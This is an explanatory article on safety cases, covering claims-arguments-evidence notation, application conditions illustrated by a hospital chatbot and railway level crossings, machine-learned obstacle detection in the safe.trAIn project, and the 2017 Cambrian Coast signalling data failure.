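# Safety cases for AI systems: how operating conditions, resources and tools enter the risk argument

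## What a safety case is and how it records conditions

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms and aircraft, and since 2024 some governments and AI developers have wanted them for the most capable AI models too. A test report might show that a train stopped within 400 metres on dry track. Engineers writing a safety case would also have to explain why 400 metres is short enough and how far the train would take to stop on wet track.

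The organisation that builds the system, called the supplier, usually writes the safety case. An independent reviewer examines it, and a board or a regulator then decides whether the system may go into use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes this sequence and the presumption behind it, that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades the reader otherwise. After approval, the system often passes to a separate deploying organisation, such as a train operator or a hospital. An application condition is anything that the user of a system must do or keep true for the safety claim to hold. Railway standards call this a "safety-related application condition".

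### From nuclear sites to AI models

Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Nuclear site licences are still granted under the Nuclear Installations Act of that year. ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, under a licence condition titled "Operating Rules".

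Other heavy industries long relied on compliance with design rules to assure safety. According to Buhl and colleagues, accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s weakened confidence in that approach because firms could follow the rules without examining the safety of their systems as a whole. In Britain, the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant changed onshore policy on major hazards. The Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988 had a similar effect offshore. Barrell (1992), then head of the Health and Safety Executive's offshore division, reported on new offshore regulations that would require safety cases. *A proactive approach to safety management* (Health Foundation, 2013) drew on six industries that use safety cases when it recommended them to healthcare.

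In 2024, two papers proposed safety cases for frontier AI models, one by Joshua Clymer and co-authors and the other by Buhl and colleagues, and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) set up a research programme on safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind added safety cases to their safety frameworks, the company-wide policies in which developers say how they will measure and limit severe risks. The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report, both from 2025, cite the two papers for their definitions of a safety case. Feakins and colleagues, who trace this history, question how much of the older method AI safety cases have kept along with the name.

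Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, suggest that a developer use a safety case to test one particular system against the framework that covers all of the company's frontier models. The developer needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the evidence to the claim.

### Claims, arguments and evidence in a small example

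Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer questions from patients due for day surgery, such as when to stop eating, which tablets to skip and where to park. A software firm supplies the chatbot and the hospital deploys it. A wrong answer about fasting could lead a patient to inhale food under anaesthetic, and a message like "my leg has swollen up since Tuesday" needs a nurse's attention.

The top claim is that the chatbot is safe enough for adult day-surgery patients at this hospital. Three smaller claims support it:

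- The chatbot's answers on fasting and medicines match the hospital's protocol.
- The chatbot forwards every message that describes an urgent symptom to a nurse.
- A nurse acts on each forwarded message before the delay does harm.

The evidence for the first claim could be a set of 2,000 past questions whose answers anaesthetists have marked. For the second, it could be a test on messages that describe symptoms, and for the third, a log of response times from a month's trial. This evidence is of little use without reasoning that connects it to the claims. Someone has to explain why 2,000 questions are enough, and why the three claims together cover the ways a patient could come to harm.

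Engineers have two common notations for drawing such a structure. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* describes the simpler one, which Adelard developed. A claim is a statement that a reader can assess as true or false. One of Adelard's examples is that all identified hazards are adequately managed in the hazard log. This log is a running list of hazards, their controls and who is responsible for each. An argument node describes how the author intends to support the claim, and authors may leave it out where the step is obvious. An evidence node usually summarises a report and links to it. Basic CAE has no separate shape for conditions, so scope and definitions go inside the claim. In the hospital example, the words "adult day-surgery patients at this hospital" state the claim's scope.

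Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) began at the University of York in the early 1990s, and its reference text is now SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a product of the Safety-Critical Systems Club. By 2014 about three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN, on figures that Feakins and colleagues cite. Claims become "goals", in rectangles, and references to evidence become "solutions", in circles. A parallelogram holds a "strategy", the reasoning between a goal and the goals beneath it. Arrows with solid heads show support, and they may never form a loop, since a goal would then support itself. (The word "argument" shifts between the notations. In CAE it means a single link between a claim and its support; in GSN it means the whole connected series of claims.)

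GSN also has three elements that attach to a goal or a strategy by hollow-headed arrows:

- A context element gives information that a reader needs in order to interpret the claim, or points to a document that contains it. In the example: "Patients aged 18 or over, writing in English."
- An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support. In the example: "The list of ways in which a patient could come to harm is complete."
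- A justification gives the author's reason for a choice. In the example: "The 15-minute limit for nurses matches the hospital's telephone advice line."

Context and assumptions apply to everything below the point where they are attached, so an author needs to state them only once. Under the SCSC standard, nothing lower in the structure may contradict the context. For example, if the context restricts the chatbot to messages in English, the supplier cannot rely on a version that machine-translates Polish. A justification applies only where it is attached, so an author who wants to use it elsewhere has to state or link it again.

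### Three kinds of application condition

The chatbot's conditions fall into three kinds, depending on what someone has to keep true. An operating limit restricts who may use the system, for what purpose and for how long. A resource condition concerns the staff, time, attention or computing power that a safeguard needs. A tool condition concerns the software used to build, test or monitor the system, including its version and settings.

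| Condition in the example | Kind | Who keeps it | Place in GSN | Place in CAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only adults use it, in English | Operating limit | Hospital, through its booking system | Context on the top goal, plus a goal that the login check works | Wording of the top claim, plus a claim about the login check |
| No conversation exceeds 20 messages | Operating limit | Supplier, in the software | Context on the goal about correct answers, plus a goal that the cut-off works | Wording of the claim about correct answers, plus a claim about the cut-off |
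| A nurse opens each forwarded message within 15 minutes | Resource condition | Ward manager | Goal with the rota and response log as its solutions | Claim with the rota and response log as evidence |
| The model and its instructions are the versions that the supplier tested | Tool condition | Supplier and hospital IT | Goal with the release record as its solution | Claim with the release record as evidence |
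| The symptom filter keeps its tested alert threshold | Tool condition | Hospital IT | Goal with a settings check as its solution | Claim with a settings check as evidence |

Sorting the conditions is useful because they fail in different ways. Software can enforce many operating limits by refusing a login or ending a conversation. A resource condition costs money every day and can lapse without any change to the product, as when two nurses call in sick and messages wait for an hour. When a tool condition lapses, the case may look intact even though its evidence describes a different system, as when the supplier moves the chatbot to a newer model but those 2,000 marked answers came from the old one.

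AI safety cases already contain all three kinds of condition, though not under these names. Buhl and colleagues include the conditions in what they call the scope of a case, along with how long the case is valid, which uses it excludes and which changes would require a new version. In their sketch of a case for a general-purpose model, people reach the model through an online interface with a free account, which is an operating limit. An AI assistant flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. This implies a resource condition, though the sketch omits the number of staff and the response time, which a working case would need. The sketch also allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and from scaffolding (the software that surrounds a model and lets it act), and for a set amount of further training. The developer must prepare a new case if the gains or training exceed these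 margins. The scaffolding margin works as a tool condition that leaves room for some improvement.

### Assumptions and conditions

An assumption is something the author believes to be true, while a condition is something that someone must keep true. "Patients describe their symptoms more or less honestly" is an assumption, because the hospital can study whether it is true but its staff can't make it true. "A nurse opens each forwarded message within 15 minutes" is a condition, and it is of little use until a named person is responsible for it.

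An assumption can become a condition. If the supplier expects only adults to use the chatbot because the hospital runs few operations on children, then "users are adults" is an assumption. It becomes a condition once the hospital agrees to check dates of birth at login, and if a fifteen-year-old then uses the chatbot, the hospital's control has failed.

The notations do not require an author to make this distinction. According to Adelard's description of GSN, an explicit assumption can indicate uncertainty or show that another party deals with the matter. The first is an assumption in the sense used here and the second is often a condition, but both go in the same oval marked "A".

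Context elements have a similar difficulty. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, set out three possible readings of a context element that refers to a system's definition. It could claim that the system in operation matches the definition, identify which system the argument is about, or point to a document where the reader can find details. We can apply these readings to "patients aged 18 or over". Under the first, the fifteen-year-old's login makes a premise false, which damages the argument. Under the second, the case does not cover that patient. Under the third, the effect depends on what the reader finds in the document.

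Graydon rules out the first reading because GSN's guidance bars authors from using context for information meant to support a claim's validity. If he is right, an engineer who writes "patients aged 18 or over" as context, meaning that the hospital must keep children out, has only described the scope and has not yet given anyone that duty. The duty needs its own goal, such as "the login check excludes patients under 18", with evidence beneath it. Buhl and colleagues similarly write in a footnote that a developer may have to show how it will prevent the uses its case excludes.

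Often the supplier cannot produce that evidence, because the login check and the nurses' rota belong to the hospital. GSN has an extension for splitting an argument into modules, which lets an author mark a goal as one that will be supported elsewhere, through a "contract" between modules. The supplier's case would then show that the 15-minute response still needs the hospital's evidence, which an assumption oval would not show.

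### The arithmetic of a conditional claim

Tests done under the stated conditions give the probability of harm when those conditions hold. The risk that patients face also includes the times when the conditions fail. With the vertical bar read as "given that", the two parts combine as follows:

P(harm) = P(harm | conditions hold) × P(conditions hold) + P(harm | conditions fail) × P(conditions fail)

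Let "harm" mean that at least one patient comes to serious harm through the chatbot on a given day. Suppose, for illustration, that every condition holds on 98% of days, and that the probability of harm on those days is 0.0001. On the other 2% of days at least one condition fails, perhaps because nobody is reading the forwarded messages, and the probability of harm is 0.1.

P(harm) = 0.0001 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.000098 + 0.002 = 0.002098

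That is about 0.0021, or about 21 times the 0.0001 that a reader would infer from the test results alone. Over 1,000 days, the hospital should expect about two days with a serious harm. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 20 or so days on which a condition fails.

The formula can also be used to compare ways of reducing the risk. If the supplier makes the chatbot ten times safer under test conditions, the total falls only from 0.002098 to about 0.00201, a 4% reduction. If the hospital halves the share of days on which conditions fail, the total drops to about 0.0011. A third option is to make failure less dangerous, for example by having the chatbot shut itself off and display a telephone number whenever no nurse is logged in. If this cuts the probability of harm on a day when conditions fail from 0.1 to 0.01, the total drops to about 0.0003.

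"Conditions fail" covers different events, such as a missing nurse and a changed alert threshold. These are unlikely to be equally dangerous, so a fuller calculation would give each its own term. An analyst can multiply the probabilities that each condition holds only if the conditions are independent. Three independent conditions that each hold on 99.3% of days would all hold on about 98% of days. But one network outage could disable both the login check and the nurses' alerts, and multiplying would give the wrong probability when failures are linked in this way.

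The supplier can estimate the 0.0001 from its own tests. For the 0.02 it needs the hospital's rotas, login records and update logs.

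## Railway signalling: conditions handed from supplier to operator

Railway suppliers rarely operate what they sell. One company may build the electronics that switch a signal, another may assemble them into a system for a particular line, and the line's own technicians may then maintain it for decades. In Europe, these organisations pass safety conditions to one another under EN 50129, a standard for electronic signalling systems from CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards.

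The current edition of CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026) sets out the evidence a railway needs before accepting a system and the activities that must follow acceptance. It mostly does not specify who does the work, provided that certain roles stay independent of each other. In a November 2024 draft of this edition, CENELEC defined a safety case as a documented demonstration that a product meets its specified safety requirements. This is narrower than "safe enough for a stated use", because a product can meet every requirement and still be dangerous if the engineers who wrote the requirements missed a hazard.

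### The parts of a signalling safety case

Signalling engineers have long divided a safety case into six parts:

- The system definition identifies the equipment and its version.
- The quality management report shows how the supplier kept mistakes out of design and manufacture.
- The safety management report covers the safety work itself, including the hazard log and the independent reviews.
- The technical safety report explains why the design is safe.
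- A part on related safety cases names the cases for components and accounts for their conditions.
- The conclusion states what the supplier claims to have shown.

Most of the engineering argument is in the technical safety report. It describes the design, then argues that the system works correctly when no component has failed, stays safe when one fails, and can withstand heat, vibration and electrical interference. It then lists the safety-related application conditions and ends with the safety qualification tests, which are trials in service before full acceptance. The conditions belong in a report about the design because each one covers something the design can't guarantee on its own. The 2026 edition also has a clause on managing these conditions, with an example template for recording them.

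According to its foreword, the 2026 edition updates the material on safety qualification tests, tools and cybersecurity, and moves much of the text about the technical safety report into a table. The foreword does not list application conditions among the significant changes. CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2018) focused on the life cycle from system architecture onwards, but the new edition starts one phase earlier, with the specification of system requirements. It also adds a short safety report for "basic integrity" functions, whose tolerable failure rate is too high for any safety integrity level (SIL).

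National standards bodies must adopt the new edition by 31 May 2027 and withdraw conflicting standards by 31 May 2029. Britain will keep the 2018 edition alongside it until then, according to BSI's *BS EN 50129* (2026). A railway that replaces part of an older system may therefore end up with old and new equipment that comply with different editions.

### Three levels of safety case

*EN 50129* has allowed safety cases at three levels since at least its 2003 edition, so a supplier that sells the same controller to many railways does not have to repeat the whole safety argument for each one. A generic product case covers a piece of equipment wherever a railway uses it. A generic application case covers a class of uses, such as signalling for single-track regional lines. A specific application case covers one installation, with its own track layout, timetable and staff.

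Only acceptance at the two generic levels is meant to carry over from one country to another. Under what the standard calls cross-acceptance, a product that one authority has accepted becomes acceptable to others without further assessment. The specific application always needs its own acceptance. Its engineers usually show separately that the design suits the site and that the installers followed the design.

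Engineers who rely on a lower-level safety case must go through all of its application conditions and, for each one, either show that their own system fulfils it or carry it forward into their own list. This rule does the same job as a "contract" between modules in Goal Structuring Notation. When a product has no safety case, as happened on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales, engineers at the next level up have no list of conditions to go through.

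### One test interval, from product to maintenance team

Suppose a supplier sells a controller that switches on the red road lights at a level crossing. It has two independent channels, either of which can turn the lights on, so only a failure of both is dangerous. Each channel fails about once in a million hours (a failure rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour) and gives no sign when it does. Technicians test both channels every T hours and repair any faults they find.

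A failed channel stays undetected for T/2 hours on average, so each channel spends about λT/2 of its time in a failed state. The other channel can fail during that time, at rate λ. Since either channel may fail first, the rate of dangerous double failures is:

2 × (λT/2) × λ = λ²T

With a test every year, T is 8,760 hours and the rate is 8.8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. SIL 4, the strictest level, requires a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, so the controller just qualifies. With a test every two years, the rate is 1.75 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and the same hardware only reaches SIL 3. The supplier's SIL 4 claim therefore holds only if the operator tests the controller more often than every 10,000 hours, or a little under 14 months.

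The supplier cannot remove the condition by having the controller test itself, because a full test switches the road lights off for a few seconds and the controller has no information about approaching trains. The supplier therefore writes in the generic product case: "Test both output channels at intervals of no more than 8,760 hours."

A second company uses the controller in a signalling system for regional lines. Its software knows where the trains are, so it can run the test automatically at night. Where that works, the company has discharged the condition by design, and with T at 24 hours, the rate of double failures falls to 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. However, the test needs 20 minutes without trains, and some lines carry freight all night. The company therefore passes on a changed condition in its generic application case. Either the timetable must leave a 20-minute gap every night, or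 someone must test the controller by hand at least every 8,760 hours. The company also has to add a new condition that someone must respond when the automatic test reports a failed channel.

The third safety case is for a particular line with 14 crossings. Its designers compare the condition with the timetable and find a nightly gap at 11 crossings. They hand the other three to the maintenance team, which schedules a manual test every 11 months to leave some margin. If a test is more than a month late, a member of staff has to guard the crossing until a technician has completed the test.

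The timetable is now part of the safety argument. If a planner adds a night train, the automatic test may stop running at several crossings, even though nobody has touched the equipment. According to CENELEC's draft, accountability for a railway is sometimes split between an owner, an operator and a maintainer. On this line the operator has to keep the gap and the maintainer has to do the manual tests, so if a condition is addressed only to "the railway", each could assume that the other is responsible for it.

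### Managing the list, and keeping it short

In 2009 CENELEC published *Application Guide for EN 50129* (CLC/TR 50506-2) for the people who write and assess these cases. It included schemes for classifying application conditions and for managing "exported constraints", the conditions that one safety case passes to another organisation. CENELEC withdrew the guide when the 2018 edition of the standard appeared.

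It makes sense to classify the crossing's conditions by who has to act on them. The signalling company acts on some during design, the installers on others during construction, and the operator and the maintainer on the rest for as long as the line is open. To manage a condition, someone has to record where it came from, why it exists, who accepted it and what evidence shows that they are meeting it. The reason is easy to leave out, but the maintenance team needs it. For example, a team that knows about the 10,000-hour limit can see that a two-week delay is tolerable but a six-month delay is not.

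Bitsch, Feucht and Gough (2009), in *Safety-Related Application Conditions*, describe the difficulties that such conditions cause and the process that Thales Rail Signalling Solutions introduced to manage them. Conditions on a subsystem can take a lot of effort to fulfil at system level, strict ones can hinder the people who use the subsystem, and a long list of them is hard to manage. Bitsch et al. warn that these burdens can keep a system from entering service.

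The more conditions a line inherits, the more often at least one of them will fail to hold. Suppose a line inherits 320 conditions and each holds 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. All 320 then hold at once only about 73% of the time (0.999³²⁰), compared with about 92% for 80 conditions. Only some lapses are dangerous, and someone has to identify which.

A condition can also be clear but impracticable. If the controller's supplier had asked for a manual test every week, the 14 crossings would need 728 tests a year. At two hours each for two technicians, that is 2,912 hours of work a year, too much for one full-time technician. The supplier could write such a condition easily and would do none of the testing, so suppliers have a reason to pass on conditions that they could have removed by design.

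Vague wording is more dangerous still. Bitsch and colleagues say an ambiguous condition can create a hazard of its own, because its readers may never take the measure its author intended. For example, a technician could follow the instruction "Maintain the controller regularly" by cleaning the lamps every spring, without ever testing the second channel.

Their remedies cover what a condition should contain, which quality criteria it should meet, and what must be true before an engineer may create one or declare it fulfilled. The Thales process was meant to improve the conditions and reduce the work of writing them, fulfilling them and proving they were fulfilled. The rules about creating conditions look the most valuable, because a supplier who has to justify each new condition has a reason to consider changing the design first.

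### Tool classes T1, T2 and T3

The nightly test at the crossing runs only if the software contains it. Suppose a programmer writes the test correctly, but the compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for the processor, drops it. A second tool, which measures how much of the code has run during testing, then wrongly reports that the missing part ran. The compiler's error leaves the crossing without its nightly test, and the second tool's error can keep anyone from noticing.

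EN 50716, the railway software standard of 2023 that replaced EN 50128, sorts tools into three classes according to the harm that an error in the tool could do:

| Class | What the tool does | Examples | What an error could do | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Produces nothing that can reach the running software | Text editor, requirements database without code generation | Neither add a defect to the software nor hide one in a test | A sensible choice of tool for the project |
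| T2 | Tests or checks the design or the software | Coverage meter, static analyser | Hide a defect that is already there | A justified choice, an analysis of how the tool could fail, a manual, and control of versions |
| T3 | Produces output that becomes part of the running software or its data | Compiler, generator of track-layout data | Put a defect into the software | Everything for T2, plus evidence that the output is correct or that checks will catch its errors |

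For a T3 tool, the developer can cite a record of successful use in similar projects, test the tool itself, or produce the software by two different routes and compare the results. Without any of this evidence, the developer needs another effective way to control the faults that the tool might introduce.

The conditions on tools come from the rules on versions. Developers may use only the versions of T2 and T3 tools that they have justified, and each new version needs its own justification. Installing a compiler update therefore changes something the safety case relies on, even if the source code stays the same.

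### Machine-learned obstacle detection in safe.trAIn

Safety cases for machine learning depend much more on tools, and the German research project safe.trAIn shows how far the railway standards can be extended to cover machine learning. Siemens led the government-funded project, which studied how a driverless regional train could detect obstacles on the track and how its developers could argue that it was safe. According to DIN, the German standards institute, the partners developed the train system as a concept and validated it in a virtual test field. Their safety case is an example, and no train has entered service on the basis of it.

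*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) is the most recent published account of the project's safety argument. Zeller and Schnitzer report that the main railway safety standards do not yet address the development of machine-learning models, and that EN 50716 describes the challenges only abstractly, in an annex.

The required failure rates are also hard for AI models to meet. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these models typically aim for an accuracy of 80–99%, which falls short of the hazard rates behind the SILs. Comparing accuracy with an hourly rate requires knowing how often the train meets an obstacle. Suppose this happens once in 1,000 hours of driving. A detector that misses 1% of obstacles then produces a hazard every 100,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is just too high even for SIL 1. To reach SIL 4, it would have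 to miss fewer than one obstacle in 100,000. Testers would need about 300,000 independent trials without a miss to support that figure with 95% confidence.

The project's method, described in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024), requires developers to list the known weaknesses of AI systems that could affect safety and show that each one is absent or under control. The paper argues that a conservative statistical approach would need an impractical number of test samples. Developers start from a broad concern such as "lack of robustness" and narrow it to the use in question, for example to fog and heavy rain. They then write a requirement that an assessor can judge as met or not met, and apply measurements and corrections until the system meets it.

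Schnitzer and colleagues' case study includes a component that marks which pixels in a camera image show railway track. One measure of its performance is intersection over union, the number of pixels in both the model's marking and the correct one, divided by the number in either. If the track covers 1,000 pixels and the model marks 1,000, of which 900 are right, the score is 900 / 1,100, or about 0.82. Deciding what score would make the train safe is much harder. The paper warns that fixed thresholds for a component can give false confidence, and it leaves the judgement to a team of safety, AI and railway experts. That judgement is the weakest part of the argument, since two competent teams could choose different thresholds.

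Zeller and Schnitzer apply the method to 22 concerns. For 17 of them, including inaccurate data labels and overfitting, they name methods or documents that can show sufficient control. The project could not show it for four:

- the gap between synthetic and real data
- unreliable behaviour in rare situations
- uncertainty in the model's output
- "data drift", in which conditions on the line move away from the data used in training

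They set aside the last concern, a change in what counts as an obstacle, because humans will not evolve during a train's lifetime. That is reasonable for people, but less so for objects left on railway lines, which now include electric scooters.

The four open concerns are serious because a driverless train depends on its detector most in rare or changed situations. Conditions on the operator can cover part of the gap. The project limits operation to an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the train may run. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) adds monitoring in service. A train that meets a situation its developers did not consider should handle it safely, for example by switching to a safe state, and send data back for the next version of the model. But someone has to provide a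 monitor that reliably recognises such situations. Methods for detecting data drift have been published, but the project had not yet applied them to its train. If a supplier passed "monitor for data drift" to the operator as an application condition, the operator would have to solve a research problem that is still open.

The inspection company TÜV NORD, a project partner, assessed the example safety case. In its final report, *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, the company finds the approach suitable in principle but less mature than the safety case for conventional software. The developers needed more thorough proof that their measures work as claimed, and the detection system did not yet reach the required range of 600 metres. The assessors expect to rely more on expert judgement of each case and less on checking compliance with rules.

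The project did not examine whether its tools were suitable. TÜV NORD considers this question far more important for machine learning than for conventional software, because tools produce the system's behaviour by training it on example data, and errors in those tools are harder to discover. By the definitions in EN 50716, training software would belong in T3, since its output becomes part of the running system, and a script that scores the trained model would belong in T2. The usual T3 evidence is hard to produce for training software because, unlike a compiler's output, the millions of numbers in a trained model have no specification to be compared with.

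The problem recurs each time a model is retrained. Railway software has traditionally changed only every few months or years because reassessment is slow, but Zeller and colleagues expect developers to update a machine-learning model throughout the train's life. They propose automating much of the testing and collecting safety-case evidence as each version is built. New versions would first run in "shadow mode", processing live data without controlling the train, and would still undergo independent assessment before release.

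## The Cambrian Coast line failure of 2017

On the morning of 20 October 2017, four trains ran along the Cambrian Coast line in north-west Wales without the seven temporary speed restrictions that should have applied. One train passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h. Nobody was hurt. The signallers' screen showed all seven restrictions as loaded, so they had no reason to suspect a problem.

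Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) opened an investigation the following February. Its report, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), traces the failure to a weakness in the safety argument. The supplier had relied on signallers to spot a failed upload of restrictions on the screen, but the fault that stopped the upload also froze the screen.

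### From the restart to the driver's report

Since 2011 the line has been a British pilot for the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS), which replaces trackside signals with a display in the driver's cab showing how far and how fast the train may go. Equipment on the train enforces these limits. Network Rail owns the track and employs the signallers, who work at Machynlleth. Ansaldo STS, now part of Hitachi, supplied the system.

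The failure involved two of Ansaldo's subsystems. The radio block centre is the computer that sends each train its permission to proceed and its speed limits. Signallers enter temporary restrictions in GEST (the name comes from the French for managing temporary signalling), which sends them to the radio block centre and keeps its own copy. GEST is also meant to display the restrictions that the radio block centre currently holds.

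Just after 23:00 on 19 October, a train at Machynlleth requested a stretch of track that it had already released and that now belonged to another train. The radio block centre restarted itself, as its software was designed to do when it detected such a conflict. These restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year. Each one wiped the temporary restrictions from the radio block centre's memory, and GEST normally sent them again, but this time it did not. The screen still showed the restrictions in place, and the signallers, following their usual procedure, let trains run again at about 23:19.

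All seven restrictions protected level crossings where people need time to see a train coming. If someone at a crossing can see 200 metres along the track, a train at 30 km/h reaches them 24 seconds after it comes into view, and a train at 80 km/h reaches them in 9 seconds. According to RAIB's interim report, *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018), stations or permanent limits already kept trains slow at many of the seven places. They did not do so between Barmouth and Llanaber, where the fourth train of the morning passed at 80 km/h.

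Its driver reported a problem with his display. The three drivers before him had reported nothing, although the railway's rules require drivers to read about temporary restrictions in a weekly notice and to report any that are missing from the display. Staff at Machynlleth tried several restarts without success, then deleted GEST's database, typed the restrictions in again and sent a test train to confirm that they appeared in the cab. Normal service resumed at 15:50.

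### How the safety argument was meant to work

The argument for temporary restrictions had five steps:

1. The signalling had to keep trains within their permitted speed at SIL 4. The European specification set a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour for the trackside equipment, with no exception for temporary restrictions.
2. Ansaldo designed the radio block centre to SIL 4, so engineers could trust a verified speed limit for as long as it stayed in that computer's memory. Permanent limits sat in non-volatile memory, which survives a restart.
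3. Temporary limits sat in volatile memory, which does not. After a restart, the radio block centre therefore depended on GEST to supply them again.
4. Ansaldo had designed GEST only to SIL 2.
5. To close the gap, Ansaldo's designers added a human check. After each restart, a signaller had to compare the restrictions on the GEST screen with a printed list, and could unlock the radio block centre only if the two matched.

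Richard Brown, an RAIB inspector, warns in *Investigating Software Failures* (2021) that interaction between subsystems can unintentionally move a safety-critical function to a subsystem of lower integrity. On the Cambrian line, each restart moved the storage of speed limits from a SIL 4 computer to a SIL 2 one.

A SIL 2 function may fail dangerously at a rate between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ per hour. To bring that down to 10⁻⁹ per hour, the signallers could miss no more than one failed upload in 100 at the lower rate, or one in 1,000 at the higher. These figures are only a rough guide, because failure rates describe random faults better than software errors. Such accuracy is already a lot to ask of someone comparing a screen with a sheet of paper at 11 pm.

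It also assumes that the screen is right whenever the upload fails. If a single fault stops the upload and leaves the old restrictions on the screen, a signaller will miss the failure every time, however careful. The human check then adds no protection against that fault, and the combined system fails as often as the fault occurs.

### One thread behind the upload and the display

The GEST server ran several small programs, known as threads, side by side. One thread exchanged messages with the signallers' terminal and another with the radio block centre. Between these two, the "Operation thread" passed the signallers' restrictions on for upload and compared what the radio block centre reported back with what the signallers had entered. The terminal marked each restriction with green flags if the two agreed and red flags if they disagreed.

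By the time the restrictions had to be reloaded into the radio block centre, the Operation thread had stopped. The threads on either side of it kept sending messages every half second, so the alarms monitoring those links did not trigger, and no alarm monitored the Operation thread itself. The terminal received new data only when the Operation thread reported a change, so it kept showing the restrictions from before the restart, all in green. GEST was supposed to enable the unlock button only after its own comparison had succeeded, but with the thread stopped, it enabled the button without a successful comparison.

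The radio block centre had an empty list of restrictions and treated it as meaning that none applied. HS1, the high-speed line between London and the Channel Tunnel, also uses control equipment from Ansaldo, but its design is more cautious. Its operator explained the differences to the rail regulator in a reply that Stewart (2020) reproduces. The computers that control routes along HS1 store the restrictions themselves. If one of them restarts, it automatically applies every protection that staff can command remotely in its area. If the signallers' display restarts, it takes its information from those computers, not its own earlier records.

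The Cambrian fault had some outward signs. After a normal restart, the flags vanish and return one at a time as each restriction loads, but with the Operation thread stopped, they all return together. Nobody had asked the signallers to watch for this, and RAIB found no evidence that they noticed anything unusual. Tests later showed that the fault would also have put an "unknown exception" message on a terminal in the equipment room, where nobody normally works. Neither the signallers' training nor Ansaldo's manual explained the message.

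A human check must not depend on the thing it checks. The signallers kept to the condition Ansaldo had given them, but the safety claim still failed because the condition covered what they should do with the screen and not where the screen got its data. The drivers had a separate source in their weekly notices, which do not pass through GEST. This check was weak, since only one driver in four spoke up, but it was independent and it ended the incident.

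Network Rail's new procedures also used independent evidence. At first, staff had to enter every restriction by hand after a restart and send a test train before normal service resumed. Later, they triggered a second restart and checked the upload against a maintenance logger connected to the lines between the computers. Brown notes that this logger had correctly recorded that the restrictions were missing during the incident.

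### How the condition was lost

The signallers' check could work only if the display got its data by a different path from the upload. The engineers who wrote GEST's software could have met that condition, but they had probably never heard of it.

Ansaldo's engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and colleagues in Spain developed the software from an earlier version of GEST. The system-level document required the display to constantly show the actual status of the restrictions. It also required the radio block centre to send its full list repeatedly, and the display to keep updating from that list. The software requirements repeated much of this but omitted the requirement to keep updating the display. Neither document called for separate data paths, so a programmer who read both could reasonably conclude that one thread should handle everything.

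In its hazard analysis, Ansaldo considered that GEST might fail to apply restrictions or display them correctly. It wrote a safety requirement that the displayed data must always be consistent with the data in GEST's servers and in the radio block centre. But it did not identify that both functions relied on one thread, and RAIB could not establish why. EN 50129 already required designers to look for single failures of this kind. Either separate paths for the upload and the feedback or an alarm that monitored the Operation thread would have prevented the incident.

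Ansaldo's records listed "test 27, GEST HMI Interface" as the test of that requirement (HMI stands for human-machine interface). Test 27 could not show that the display would stay consistent with the radio block centre, or that signallers would get an alert if the software failed. Anyone who followed the paperwork from the hazard to the requirement and on to a completed test would have found no gap. To find the flaw, someone had to read the test and ask what result would have counted against the requirement. A suitable test would have deliberately stopped parts of the software while someone watched the screen. Ansaldo's engineers did this in a laboratory in 2018 and reproduced the failure.

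Testers cannot try every combination of faults in complex software, so validation normally includes a theoretical analysis of how the software might fail. Ansaldo could not give RAIB any documented analysis that identified this requirement as vulnerable to the failure of one thread.

### A safety argument from an unfinished project

GEST also lacked a generic product safety case, the lowest of the three levels described in the last section. Such a case would have set out what GEST could be trusted to do by itself and under which conditions. Ansaldo instead covered GEST in the safety case for the Cambrian line's control centre and based its argument on a project in eastern France, where it was adapting the same Spanish software for a high-speed line. The Cambrian documents analysed only the differences between the two versions.

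The GEST safety report, which Ansaldo wrote and Network Rail countersigned, stated in the present tense that the French product met its safety requirements and achieved SIL 2. It did not mention that the French design was incomplete and might change. The Cambrian system was fully in service by March 2011. According to the dates Hitachi gave the regulator, the French signalling first went into service in December 2013.

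One reviewer, the independent safety assessor Lloyd's Register Rail, did question this. It raised a category 1 comment, the most serious kind, because it had seen no report of a full independent assessment of the correct French version, and it asked Ansaldo for one. Ansaldo replied that GEST had no product safety case because SNCF, the French state railway, had not required one. It supplied SNCF's review of an Ansaldo document about the whole French signalling system. That review contained five issues relevant to GEST, all closed. Lloyd's Register Rail concluded that the French version had undergone independent assessment, with no significant issues outstanding, and closed the comment.

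SNCF's review was poor support for that conclusion. SNCF had reviewed a document about a whole system, for a different railway, before the design was final. It had no reason to ask whether signallers in Wales could rely on the GEST screen as a safety check. According to RAIB, Network Rail's review panel might have asked for more assurance if the assessor had left the comment open.

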